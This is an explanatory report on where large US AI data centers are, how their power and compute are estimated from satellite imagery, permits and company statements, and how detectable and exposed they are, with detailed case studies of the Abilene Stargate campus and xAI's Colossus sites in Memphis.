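# Where US and Chinese AI Compute Is Located, and How Detectable and Exposed It Is

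## What an AI data center is and why its location matters

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings under one owner or operator, that houses chips designed for training and running AI models. Developers of the most capable models need hundreds of thousands of these chips and concentrate them in very large sites. A fairly small number of places therefore hold much of the world's AI compute, meaning the processing capacity of AI chips rather than ordinary servers. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, covers 96 AI data centers in its public database, most of them in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 46% of all deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

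A data center's location determines whose laws apply to it and which armed forces could reach it. Its size and surroundings affect how much an outside observer can learn about it.

### What stands on a campus

The largest sites are campuses of several data center buildings, which usually open in phases. Each building contains data halls, which are rooms filled with rows of racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. One widely used rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Engineers pack AI chips this tightly because the chips have to exchange data very quickly, which is easier over short links.

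The halls also contain storage systems and the switches that connect the servers, but these use little of the power. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that servers use around 60% of the electricity in modern data centers of all kinds, storage around 5%, and networking no more than 5%. Cooling's share varies far more, from about 7% in the big cloud companies' efficient facilities to over 30% in less efficient ones that ordinary firms run for themselves.

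Nearly all the electrical energy that IT equipment consumes ends up as heat, according to *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, a 2026 conference paper on waste heat by Umland, Goetzler and colleagues. A chip computes by switching billions of tiny transistors on and off, and each switch pushes a little electric charge through material that resists it, which warms the chip. Very little of the energy leaves in any other form, since the results of the computation leave the building as faint pulses of light in a glass fibre. If the computing equipment draws 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), the site has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat for as long as the equipment runs at that level. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* compares the heat from a single AI rack to that of 30 gas boilers.

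Fans alone cannot remove that much heat from so small a space. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up heat and passes it to a water loop, which carries it out of the hall. From there, operators mostly use one of two systems:

- **A water-cooled chiller with a cooling tower.** The chiller works like a refrigerator and moves the heat into another loop of water. That loop runs outside to a tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest.
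- **An air-cooled chiller.** Fans pull outside air across the refrigerator coils. This consumes much less water, but it generally takes more electricity.

Both systems need open air, so their equipment stands around the building or on its roof. From above, it usually looks like rows of rectangular units with fans on top.

The electrical equipment takes up a lot of ground too. A substation lowers the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level the site can use. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab crowded with boxes and cables, while in China it often has a building over it, with only the cables showing. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows beside the halls in case the main supply fails, and batteries supply power until the generators start. Plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include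 238 diesel generators. Some campuses also have their own power plants, usually gas turbines, that supply the data center directly instead of through the grid. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires generating capacity 30% to 70% above the data center's demand.

Fibre-optic cables connect the campus to the outside world, and it usually doesn't need to be close to its users. Epoch AI gives the example of a model in Texas answering a user in New York. The signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to cover the distance, while the model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words, so moving the building closer would barely shorten the wait. A few uses, such as self-driving cars, may need faster responses, but developers can train and run language models wherever they can get enough power.

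### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

People in the industry usually describe a data center by its power capacity. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a site drawing 1 GW uses as much electricity as about a million US homes. Capacity is an upper limit, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of it because some equipment is always idle or under maintenance.

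There are two ways of stating the capacity of the same site, and announcements do not always make clear which one they use. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment: servers, storage and networking. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, conversion losses, lighting and other overheads. The ratio between them is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

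A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 needs 140 MW of facility power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. The 96 sites in its database total 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, so mistaking facility power for IT power would overstate the total by about 30%.

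Companies tend to publish ordinary PUE, which compares average energy use over a period such as a year. It is usually a little lower than peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025.

Analysts can't work out how much computing a site can do from its power alone, because some chips do far more per watt than others. They therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI work in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI bases the conversion on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI training. An H100's peak speed in this format is just under two quadrillion operations per second. This is a theoretical maximum from the manufacturer's data sheet, so two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ in how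 much useful work they do.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, or one kilowatt each. This roughly holds at the largest sites. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has 946 MW of IT power and about 1.11 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW but only about 818,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.27 kilowatts each. SpaceXAI relies mainly on Nvidia GPUs, while Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips. New Carlisle is the largest known AI data center by power and Colossus 2 is the largest by compute, so a claim that a site is "the world's biggest" needs to specify the measure.

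### Finding a site, sizing it and reaching it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a huge government AI project in the American desert would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". Both claims may well be true, but they need different evidence. A photograph can show that a campus exists, but not whether an enemy missile could reach it, and it may not show what the chips inside are doing. Assessing a site therefore means asking whether an outsider can find it, whether the outsider can learn its size and use, and whether an attacker can reach it by force.

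Large data centers are often easy to find. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power. In practice, the search tends to start with a written source, such as a news report. Epoch AI's researchers read in the press that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. To tell a data center from a warehouse or a factory, they look for the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

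The method is not always reliable. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They see some promise in thermal imaging, which records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, because a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. This would help show that a building is in use, but would reveal little about what it is used for.

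Once an observer has found a site, they can roughly estimate its size from its cooling equipment, which has to match the heat the site produces. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between about 70 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

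It is harder to establish who uses a data center than how large it is. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites but a user for only 71, and marks some of those names as speculative. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, and the contracts often keep secret which company uses which building. The user may also be in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper with data on several hundred systems, notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can reach many systems remotely.

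In this report, detectability means how likely an outside observer is to find a site, recognise it as an AI data center and estimate its size. Exposure means how readily a non-nuclear attack could reach it, given the distance, the defences and the attacker's capabilities. A site can be easy to detect but hard to attack, or the reverse. A gigawatt campus deep inside a large country may be easy to see in commercial satellite images but beyond the reach of most armed forces. A much smaller building near a hostile border may be within range of cheap drones even if it attracts little notice.

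Governments and researchers have several reasons to ask where AI compute is and how detectable and exposed it is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and enforcement officials need to know where chips end up. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, treats smuggling as a large-scale problem and assesses ways to verify a chip's location. Parties to a possible agreement limiting AI development would want to check that nobody was running an undeclared site, meaning a data center whose owner or government has not disclosed its existence or purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining satellite images and open-source information with inspections of suspect sites. Civil protection is a more immediate concern, because attackers have already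 targeted data centers in conflict zones, according to the IEA, and people live and work near many data centers. Some theories of deterrence, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, rely on the threat of sabotage, so they also require each side to know where its rival's compute is.

Most public knowledge about AI data centers comes from open sources. Epoch AI, for example, buys commercial satellite images and reads permits, company statements and news reports. Permits are especially useful in the United States, where a data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. The application may give the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner's name. Other countries have different rules, and some US local governments put less online than others. Public maps may therefore omit data centers in places where few records are available.

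What intelligence agencies know is not public. They can combine data from their own satellites with intercepted communications and reports from informants, and Koopmanschap and Barten concede that it is hard to estimate from outside how much this reveals. A US Senate bill, the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), suggests which information might stay secret. The bill, introduced by Senators Husted and Warner, would have the Secretaries of Commerce and State report to Congress on China's AI capabilities, including the locations, energy capacity and computing capacity of the data centers that China uses for advanced AI. It allows a classified annex, and its list of what the unclassified part must contain includes the number of AI chips that leading Chinese firms produce but not the locations of the data centers.

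## Abilene, Texas: estimating a site's power and compute from public evidence

Abilene, in west-central Texas, has the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the campus's eight buildings had 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026. Only Colossus 2 has more compute in Epoch AI's database. These figures include two buildings that Oracle had not yet confirmed as delivered. Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that they were running.

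Lancium, a Houston energy technology company, owns the campus land and leases part of it to Crusoe, which builds the data centers. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe started on the first two buildings in June 2024 and on the other six in March 2025, in a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, as Converge Digest reported.

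### Why the campus is in Abilene

The site began as a plan for Bitcoin mining, which also needs a lot of cheap electricity. In December 2021 Lancium announced a campus of about 800 acres there. In Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021), Lancium co-founder Michael McNamara said the company chose the site for its nearby wind and solar power, good workforce and room to grow.

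Wind and solar farms in Texas often produce more than the power lines can carry or customers will buy, so their owners have to discard some of the output. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* puts this loss at an average of 1.2 GW across the state's main grid in 2024, about as much as the whole campus needs at its peak. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, says that moving data is easier than moving energy.

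The surplus could not run the campus alone because it varies with the weather, while the chips run day and night. So Crusoe also built a gas-fired power plant of about 350 MW, which let it start the first buildings sooner. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, dates the plant's completion to January 2026. In April 2026 the campus was drawing on both the plant and the grid, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Oracle (2025) says the plant will eventually serve only as backup, in place of the usual diesel generators.

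Land was easy to get in Abilene. Christopher Collins, a journalist quoted by Construction Owners, said the area has a lot of undeveloped space because Abilene has no big cities around it and isn't a suburb.

Local government also helped. The Development Corporation of Abilene, which recruits employers to the city, arranged for the city to annex the land in 2021 and negotiated the first tax abatements that the city and Taylor County had granted in over a decade. Such abatements, under Chapter 312 of the Texas tax code, exempt part of a new investment from local property tax for some years. The city and county amended the agreements in 2025, after the project had grown from two buildings and $3.4 billion to eight buildings and more than $47 billion.

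Even with the abatements, the city expects $22.6 million a year in property tax for 20 years, equal to 32% of its 2025 property tax budget. These figures come from the Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for an economic development award, so they present the deal favorably.

### Finding the campus and following its construction

Epoch AI already knew about the Abilene site from its older database of GPU clusters, which it had compiled mainly from company disclosures and press reports. Its researchers found some other sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

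A project the size of Abilene would be hard to keep secret. Oracle counted more than 6,400 construction workers on site each day in September 2025.

Once the researchers have a location, they use two kinds of optical imagery. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places often, and their images are free to download. These are coarse but show when builders clear the land and put roofs on. For finer detail, Epoch AI buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, sharp enough for an analyst to count the fans on a cooling unit. At Abilene, the commercial images show rows of rectangular units beside the buildings, each with 24 fans, and the researchers recognise the units as air-cooled chillers.

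The cooling water stays in a closed loop, so Oracle expects each building to need about 12,625 gallons a year, roughly an eighth of what an American household uses.

It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating, so Epoch AI looks for small signs. In an image from 26 September 2025, cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Epoch AI concluded that only Building 1 was fully operational. The table shows how it dated each later step.

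| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Satellite image and a Crusoe announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Finished exteriors in March and an Oracle statement in April |
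| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's call with investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Estimate from how long Building 3 took |

Epoch AI initially overestimated how much of the Abilene campus was operating. The April 2026 version of its report *OpenAI Stargate* put current capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power because it counted four buildings as operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in a March image, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which fits two buildings. A later version of the report gives 0.3 GW. Epoch AI had the size of the buildings right, but a building can look finished for weeks before its chips are running, and counting all four doubled the estimate of operating capacity.

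### Permits and company statements

Analysts use permits to learn what a company plans to build, since satellite images show only what it has built so far. Texas requires an air-quality permit for a gas plant, and Crusoe applied for one in January 2025. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has collected the campus's public filings, lists the plant in that application at 360.5 MW. Epoch AI used the blueprints included in the application for the first two buildings.

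Generator permits are useful because companies often buy enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak. At Abilene, an analyst who relied on that rule and had only this permit would have badly underestimated the campus. The plant's 360.5 MW is more than the first two buildings need, but less than a third of what all eight need. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity well below peak power is becoming more common at the largest sites.

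Building filings give floor areas, costs and expected dates. One filing in Lockwood's collection describes a 484,960-square-foot building that would cost $292 million, with another $384 million for fitting out the interior by December 2025. Epoch AI used a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation to date the start of Building 2. The applicant expected to complete four data halls and an office on 24 December 2025. That date was plausible because the building looked unfinished in September but as complete as Building 1 by 15 January.

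A permit shows only what a developer intends to build, and plans can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025, and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW.

Companies also publish details about their sites. In its impact report, Crusoe gave the power of the first phase as 206 MW and said that each building could hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Oracle's fact sheet on Stargate is marked "Confidential – Oracle Internal" but is publicly available on the website of Jodey Arrington, a Texas congressman.

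Company statements need careful reading because firms like to announce progress early. On 30 September 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that the two-building first phase was "up and running". In a fact sheet dated a week earlier, Oracle mentioned only one running building, which matches what Epoch AI's researchers saw in the satellite image.

### From fans to megawatts

To turn a count of cooling units into an estimate of power, Epoch AI needs to know how much heat each unit can remove. Its researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate versions of the model. The rest is arithmetic:

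IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is included because the chillers also remove heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment that does no computing. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power.

Building 1 at Abilene can serve as an example. Crusoe's 206 MW for two buildings gives 103 MW of IT power each, and Oracle later gave a figure that works out the same: 618 MW for six buildings. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, the facility power is:

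103 MW × 1.4 ≈ 144 MW

The chillers beside the building should then total 103 to 144 MW of cooling. If an analyst counted fans and got 300 MW, they would have either miscounted the fans or misidentified the equipment.

Crusoe says it designs its data centers for a PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, but that is an average, so it is consistent with a peak of 1.4.

### From megawatts to chips

The next step is to estimate how many chips the building can power:

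number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches that link them. For Nvidia's GB200 racks the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so a chip with a rating of 1.2 kilowatts needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power in all. For Building 1 this gives:

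103,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 49,300 chips

This is very close to Crusoe's figure of 50,000. Analysts can also use the formula in reverse to estimate IT power from a known number of chips. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but companies seldom publish their chip counts.

The power figure also helps clarify what Crusoe meant by 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" in its report. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so 50,000 of them would hold 3.6 million GPUs and need more than 5 GW, which is impossible for one building. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, but 50,000 of those would need about 206 MW, twice what the building has. Of the three readings, only 50,000 single GPUs fits the building's power supply.

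The last formula converts the chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed per chip ÷ peak speed of an H100

Epoch AI's total for the campus implies a peak speed of about 5.04 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip, against 1.979 quadrillion for an H100. For one building:

50,000 × 5.04 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 127,000 H100-equivalents

Oracle's delivery figures allow a further check. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors on 10 September 2026 that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That implies about 69,000 in the earlier quarter and 200,000 over the half-year. Four more buildings came into use in that time, so each received about 50,000. Epoch AI's date of 23 May for buildings 3 and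 4 therefore seems a little early, since 69,000 chips would not have filled them both.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI compared six estimates of the facility power of a single Abilene building, some from direct reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. Eight buildings at 147 MW come to 1.18 GW, in line with the 1.2 GW that Crusoe has announced. The lowest and highest estimates would put the campus at 1.1 and 1.5 GW.

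The six estimates are probably not fully independent, because Crusoe's report supplied both a power figure and the number of chips. If Crusoe had exaggerated both, the two would still have agreed. The cooling equipment and substations are better evidence in that respect, since a company has to pay for them. Other observers have reached similar figures. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, puts the first two buildings at 120 MW each but doesn't specify whether that is IT or facility power.

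Few sites have as many sources as Abilene, and at some others Epoch AI has to rely on the cooling model alone. The best test of that model so far comes from a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these features. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is about 212 MW by standard industry conversions and within 1% of the model's estimate.

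The Omaha result is impressive, but it tests only the first half of the method. The 210.5 MW is the amount of heat the towers can remove, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building on the campus only 79 MW of IT power. Spare towers or ordinary servers alongside the AI chips might explain the gap. Anyone who treated the cooling capacity as IT power would have overestimated the building's AI compute by a factor of more than two.

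Epoch AI has also compared the model's estimates with other evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values. The errors were larger at first, but the researchers then tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it may be less accurate for a new site. The wider margin of a factor of 1.4 is a better guide for new sites, though one estimate in five still falls outside it.

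Part of the uncertainty arises because the same cooling unit can remove as little as half or as much as twice the heat the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. According to TechSpot, much of this variation comes from fan speed, which an analyst cannot determine from a still image.

The model can be badly wrong if the analyst picks the wrong type of cooling equipment, as with the false reading of 1.5 GW at Microsoft's Fairwater campus. Each cooling-tower fan at Omaha provides about 15 MW of cooling because evaporation removes most of the heat. The air-cooled condensers at Fairwater remove far less heat per fan. The Fairwater reading was plainly impossible, but a similar mistake that produced a believable number would be much harder to catch.

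Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans to count, so the researchers rely on permits and company statements. They expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. For now, the method works least well on one of the largest owners of AI chips.

Estimates of compute are less certain than estimates of power because they also depend on which chips are inside. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it assumes a company installed whatever chips it was buying about three months earlier. Google's three buildings in Omaha each have 79 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI estimates about 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first, which opened in 2024, and about 111,000 in the third, which opened in 2026. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with newer ones, its compute could nearly triple with no visible change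 outside.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

We know that OpenAI uses Abilene only because the companies involved have said so. Crusoe said in September 2025 that the campus was already running both training and inference (running finished models for users). A year later, Magouyrk told investors that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been trained there. Satellite images could not have revealed this, because the chillers remove the same kind of heat whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

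The method estimates capacity rather than consumption, so it does not measure how heavily the chips are used. SynMax used thermal images from a drone to confirm that the first two buildings at Abilene were running, but neither the method nor such images can identify the customer.

The customer can also change during construction. After OpenAI decided against the expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took it over in March 2026, with Crusoe still as the builder. The two companies will be neighbours in one of the country's largest AI complexes (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's part will have about 900 MW of facility power. An analyst who knew that OpenAI used the first eight buildings, and had only images of the new ones, would probably have attributed that capacity to OpenAI too.

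## Memphis, Tennessee: a site chosen for speed and checked from the air

xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded that is now part of SpaceX, chose Memphis for an empty factory, whereas the developers at Abilene built on open land near cheap wind power. In April 2024 xAI began converting the factory, a former Electrolux appliance plant. It filled the building with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. This site, Colossus 1, was the largest AI data center by compute from September 2024 until June 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site overtook it.

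xAI did much the same with Colossus 2. In March 2025 it bought a Memphis warehouse of about a million square feet and 100 acres of land beside it. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that the company had cooling for about 200 MW there within six months. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to get that far.

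### From 100,000 chips to more than a gigawatt

The table combines the construction logs in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* with the newest figures from its database.

| Date | Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| 22 July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 230,000 | 276,000 | 340 MW |
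| 19 October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Newest estimate | Colossus 2 | – | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

The first group of chips at Colossus 2 matched the total compute of Colossus 1 with about 30% less power because the chips were newer.

Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data center by power as well as by compute. As recently as 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, but Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. In August, Epoch AI did not expect the next increase until February 2027, so construction seems to have gone faster than it forecast. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, say that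 one of the new buildings took only about five months.

xAI no longer has these chips to itself. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, and it also uses part of Colossus 2, as does the coding software company Cursor.

### Finding the power first and the permits later

An empty factory saves construction time, but it doesn't come with enough electricity for 100,000 AI chips. The existing substation next to Colossus 1 could supply 8 MW. The Memphis utility was still working on xAI's initial requests for power when the company announced plans for a rapid expansion (Mathews, 2025, *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty "Colossus" expansion plans*). By May 2025 the utility was delivering 150 MW, but the computing equipment alone could draw 278 MW.

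xAI made up the difference with gas turbines, many of them rented. A company can bring in a turbine on a trailer and run it while the utility is still building a substation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the rented turbines at Colossus 1 at about 240 MW in September 2025.

Colossus 2 needed far more power. The Memphis utility's record demand is about 3,500 MW, according to a Daily Memphian report quoted in 512 Pixels' *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power*. A one-gigawatt site would add more than a quarter to that. At first xAI considered putting 40 to 90 turbines at the new site itself, according to documents described in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025).

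By then the turbines at Colossus 1 had angered many people in Memphis. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. Mississippi regulators let xAI run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have chosen Mississippi because it expected faster approval, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are more confident that this was the reason.

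SpaceX still builds its sites so fast that it often finds the power supply during construction, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. This speed has also led to legal trouble. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI over 27 turbines in Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that SpaceX has warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

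On-site generation also makes a data center easier to notice. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts look for rows of identical units facing the same way, with round exhaust stacks and square air filters. Backup generators are smaller and look more like shipping containers. Batteries are visible too. Company and utility executives called the battery at xAI's Memphis hub the nation's biggest but gave few details. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports that a July 2026 satellite image shows 720 Tesla Megapacks there.

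Exhaust gas is a weaker clue. A study that TIME reported in August 2025 used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide in the area had risen by 3% since xAI arrived. A change this small would be unlikely to lead an analyst to an unknown data center.

### Counting turbines

Residents noticed the turbines at Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024. On 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, asked the county health department for any permits, and the department found none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April the center released aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at the site. This chronology comes from the center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The center was a party to the dispute, but other observers have confirmed its main counts.

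An ordinary photograph shows how many turbines are on a site, but it usually can't show how many are running. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The center then arranged another flight, this time with a thermal camera. A running turbine is much hotter than an idle one, and the images showed more than 30 hot turbines. The Guardian counted 33, according to the software developer Simon Willison, whose blog links to the images (Willison, 2025). The images disproved the mayor's statement, though they captured only one moment and couldn't show how often each turbine ran.

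Neither kind of image could show whether the turbines were legal. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that none of the turbines had a permit until 2 July 2025, when the county approved 15. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI already had permission for 15 turbines and exceeded it, but 15 was only the number in its application. xAI's defenders argued that temporary turbines needed no permit for up to 364 days, and the county agreed. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that even portable turbines need one.

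The number of turbines in Memphis then fell. Belanger (2025) reported in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* that 24 were on site when the permit was approved. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from 19 October and concluded that xAI was keeping to its limit.

That conclusion is fair for Colossus 1 on that day, but it is weak evidence about xAI as a whole. The company had already started putting turbines in Southaven, which an analyst counting only those in Memphis would have missed. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described seven 35 MW turbines as operating there in mid-September. Epoch AI was more cautious because the turbines did not look fully connected in an image from 8 September, though they did by 19 October.

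In late January 2026, a reporter for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* repeated the thermal test in Southaven by flying a drone near the plant. Several experts who examined the footage found 15 of the 27 turbines running, although none had a permit. Public records Floodlight obtained indicated that 18 had run at some point since November, so the single flight had missed a few. Mississippi's regulator did not dispute that turbines were running, but argued that they needed no permit under state law because they were portable. In March 2026 it granted xAI a permit for 41 turbines.

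### Counting chillers

A site with its own turbines may also draw power from the grid, so analysts estimated the Memphis site's capacity from its cooling, as they did at Abilene.

This gave only a rough estimate for Colossus 1. The Federation of American Scientists gives Epoch AI's range as about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The range is enough to distinguish Colossus 1 from an ordinary data center, but it is too wide to show whether the 300 MW xAI had requested from the utility would be enough to run the site without turbines.

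Colossus 1 had both air-cooled chillers and cooling towers, and in September 2025 Epoch AI saw that xAI had removed some chillers while still adding towers. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW, then restored it in November, when the utility expected to connect another substation.

Chip counts later gave a firmer figure for the site's power. Musk had published a breakdown totaling 230,000 chips, from which Epoch AI estimates 340 MW of IT power. When Anthropic rented the site, it announced more than 220,000 chips and more than 300 MW. The figures roughly agree, although Anthropic may well have got its numbers from SpaceX.

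The count at Colossus 2 was more precise. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from 22 August 2025. They estimated the total cooling capacity at about 200 MW, or 1.7 MW per chiller, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in its image from 8 September and also estimated 200 MW.

SpaceX later provided a way to check the estimate. In the filing for its stock market listing, it described the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone. With the 14% it normally adds for switches and other equipment, the IT power comes to:

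210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW

The 200 MW estimate was therefore about 16% too low, unless xAI added more chillers before it started the cluster. Even a 16% error is small for a method whose results can be off by a factor of two.

The chiller count showed how much cooling capacity the building had in August, but not whether any chips were running. Epoch AI dates the start of the cluster to about 19 October, partly because the batteries and turbines looked finished by then. Epoch AI also relied on Musk's posts, so the date's agreement with SpaceX's filing is not fully independent evidence. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could see neither a substation nor turbines at the site in the August image, and they found the power source in Mississippi.

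### The gigawatt announcement

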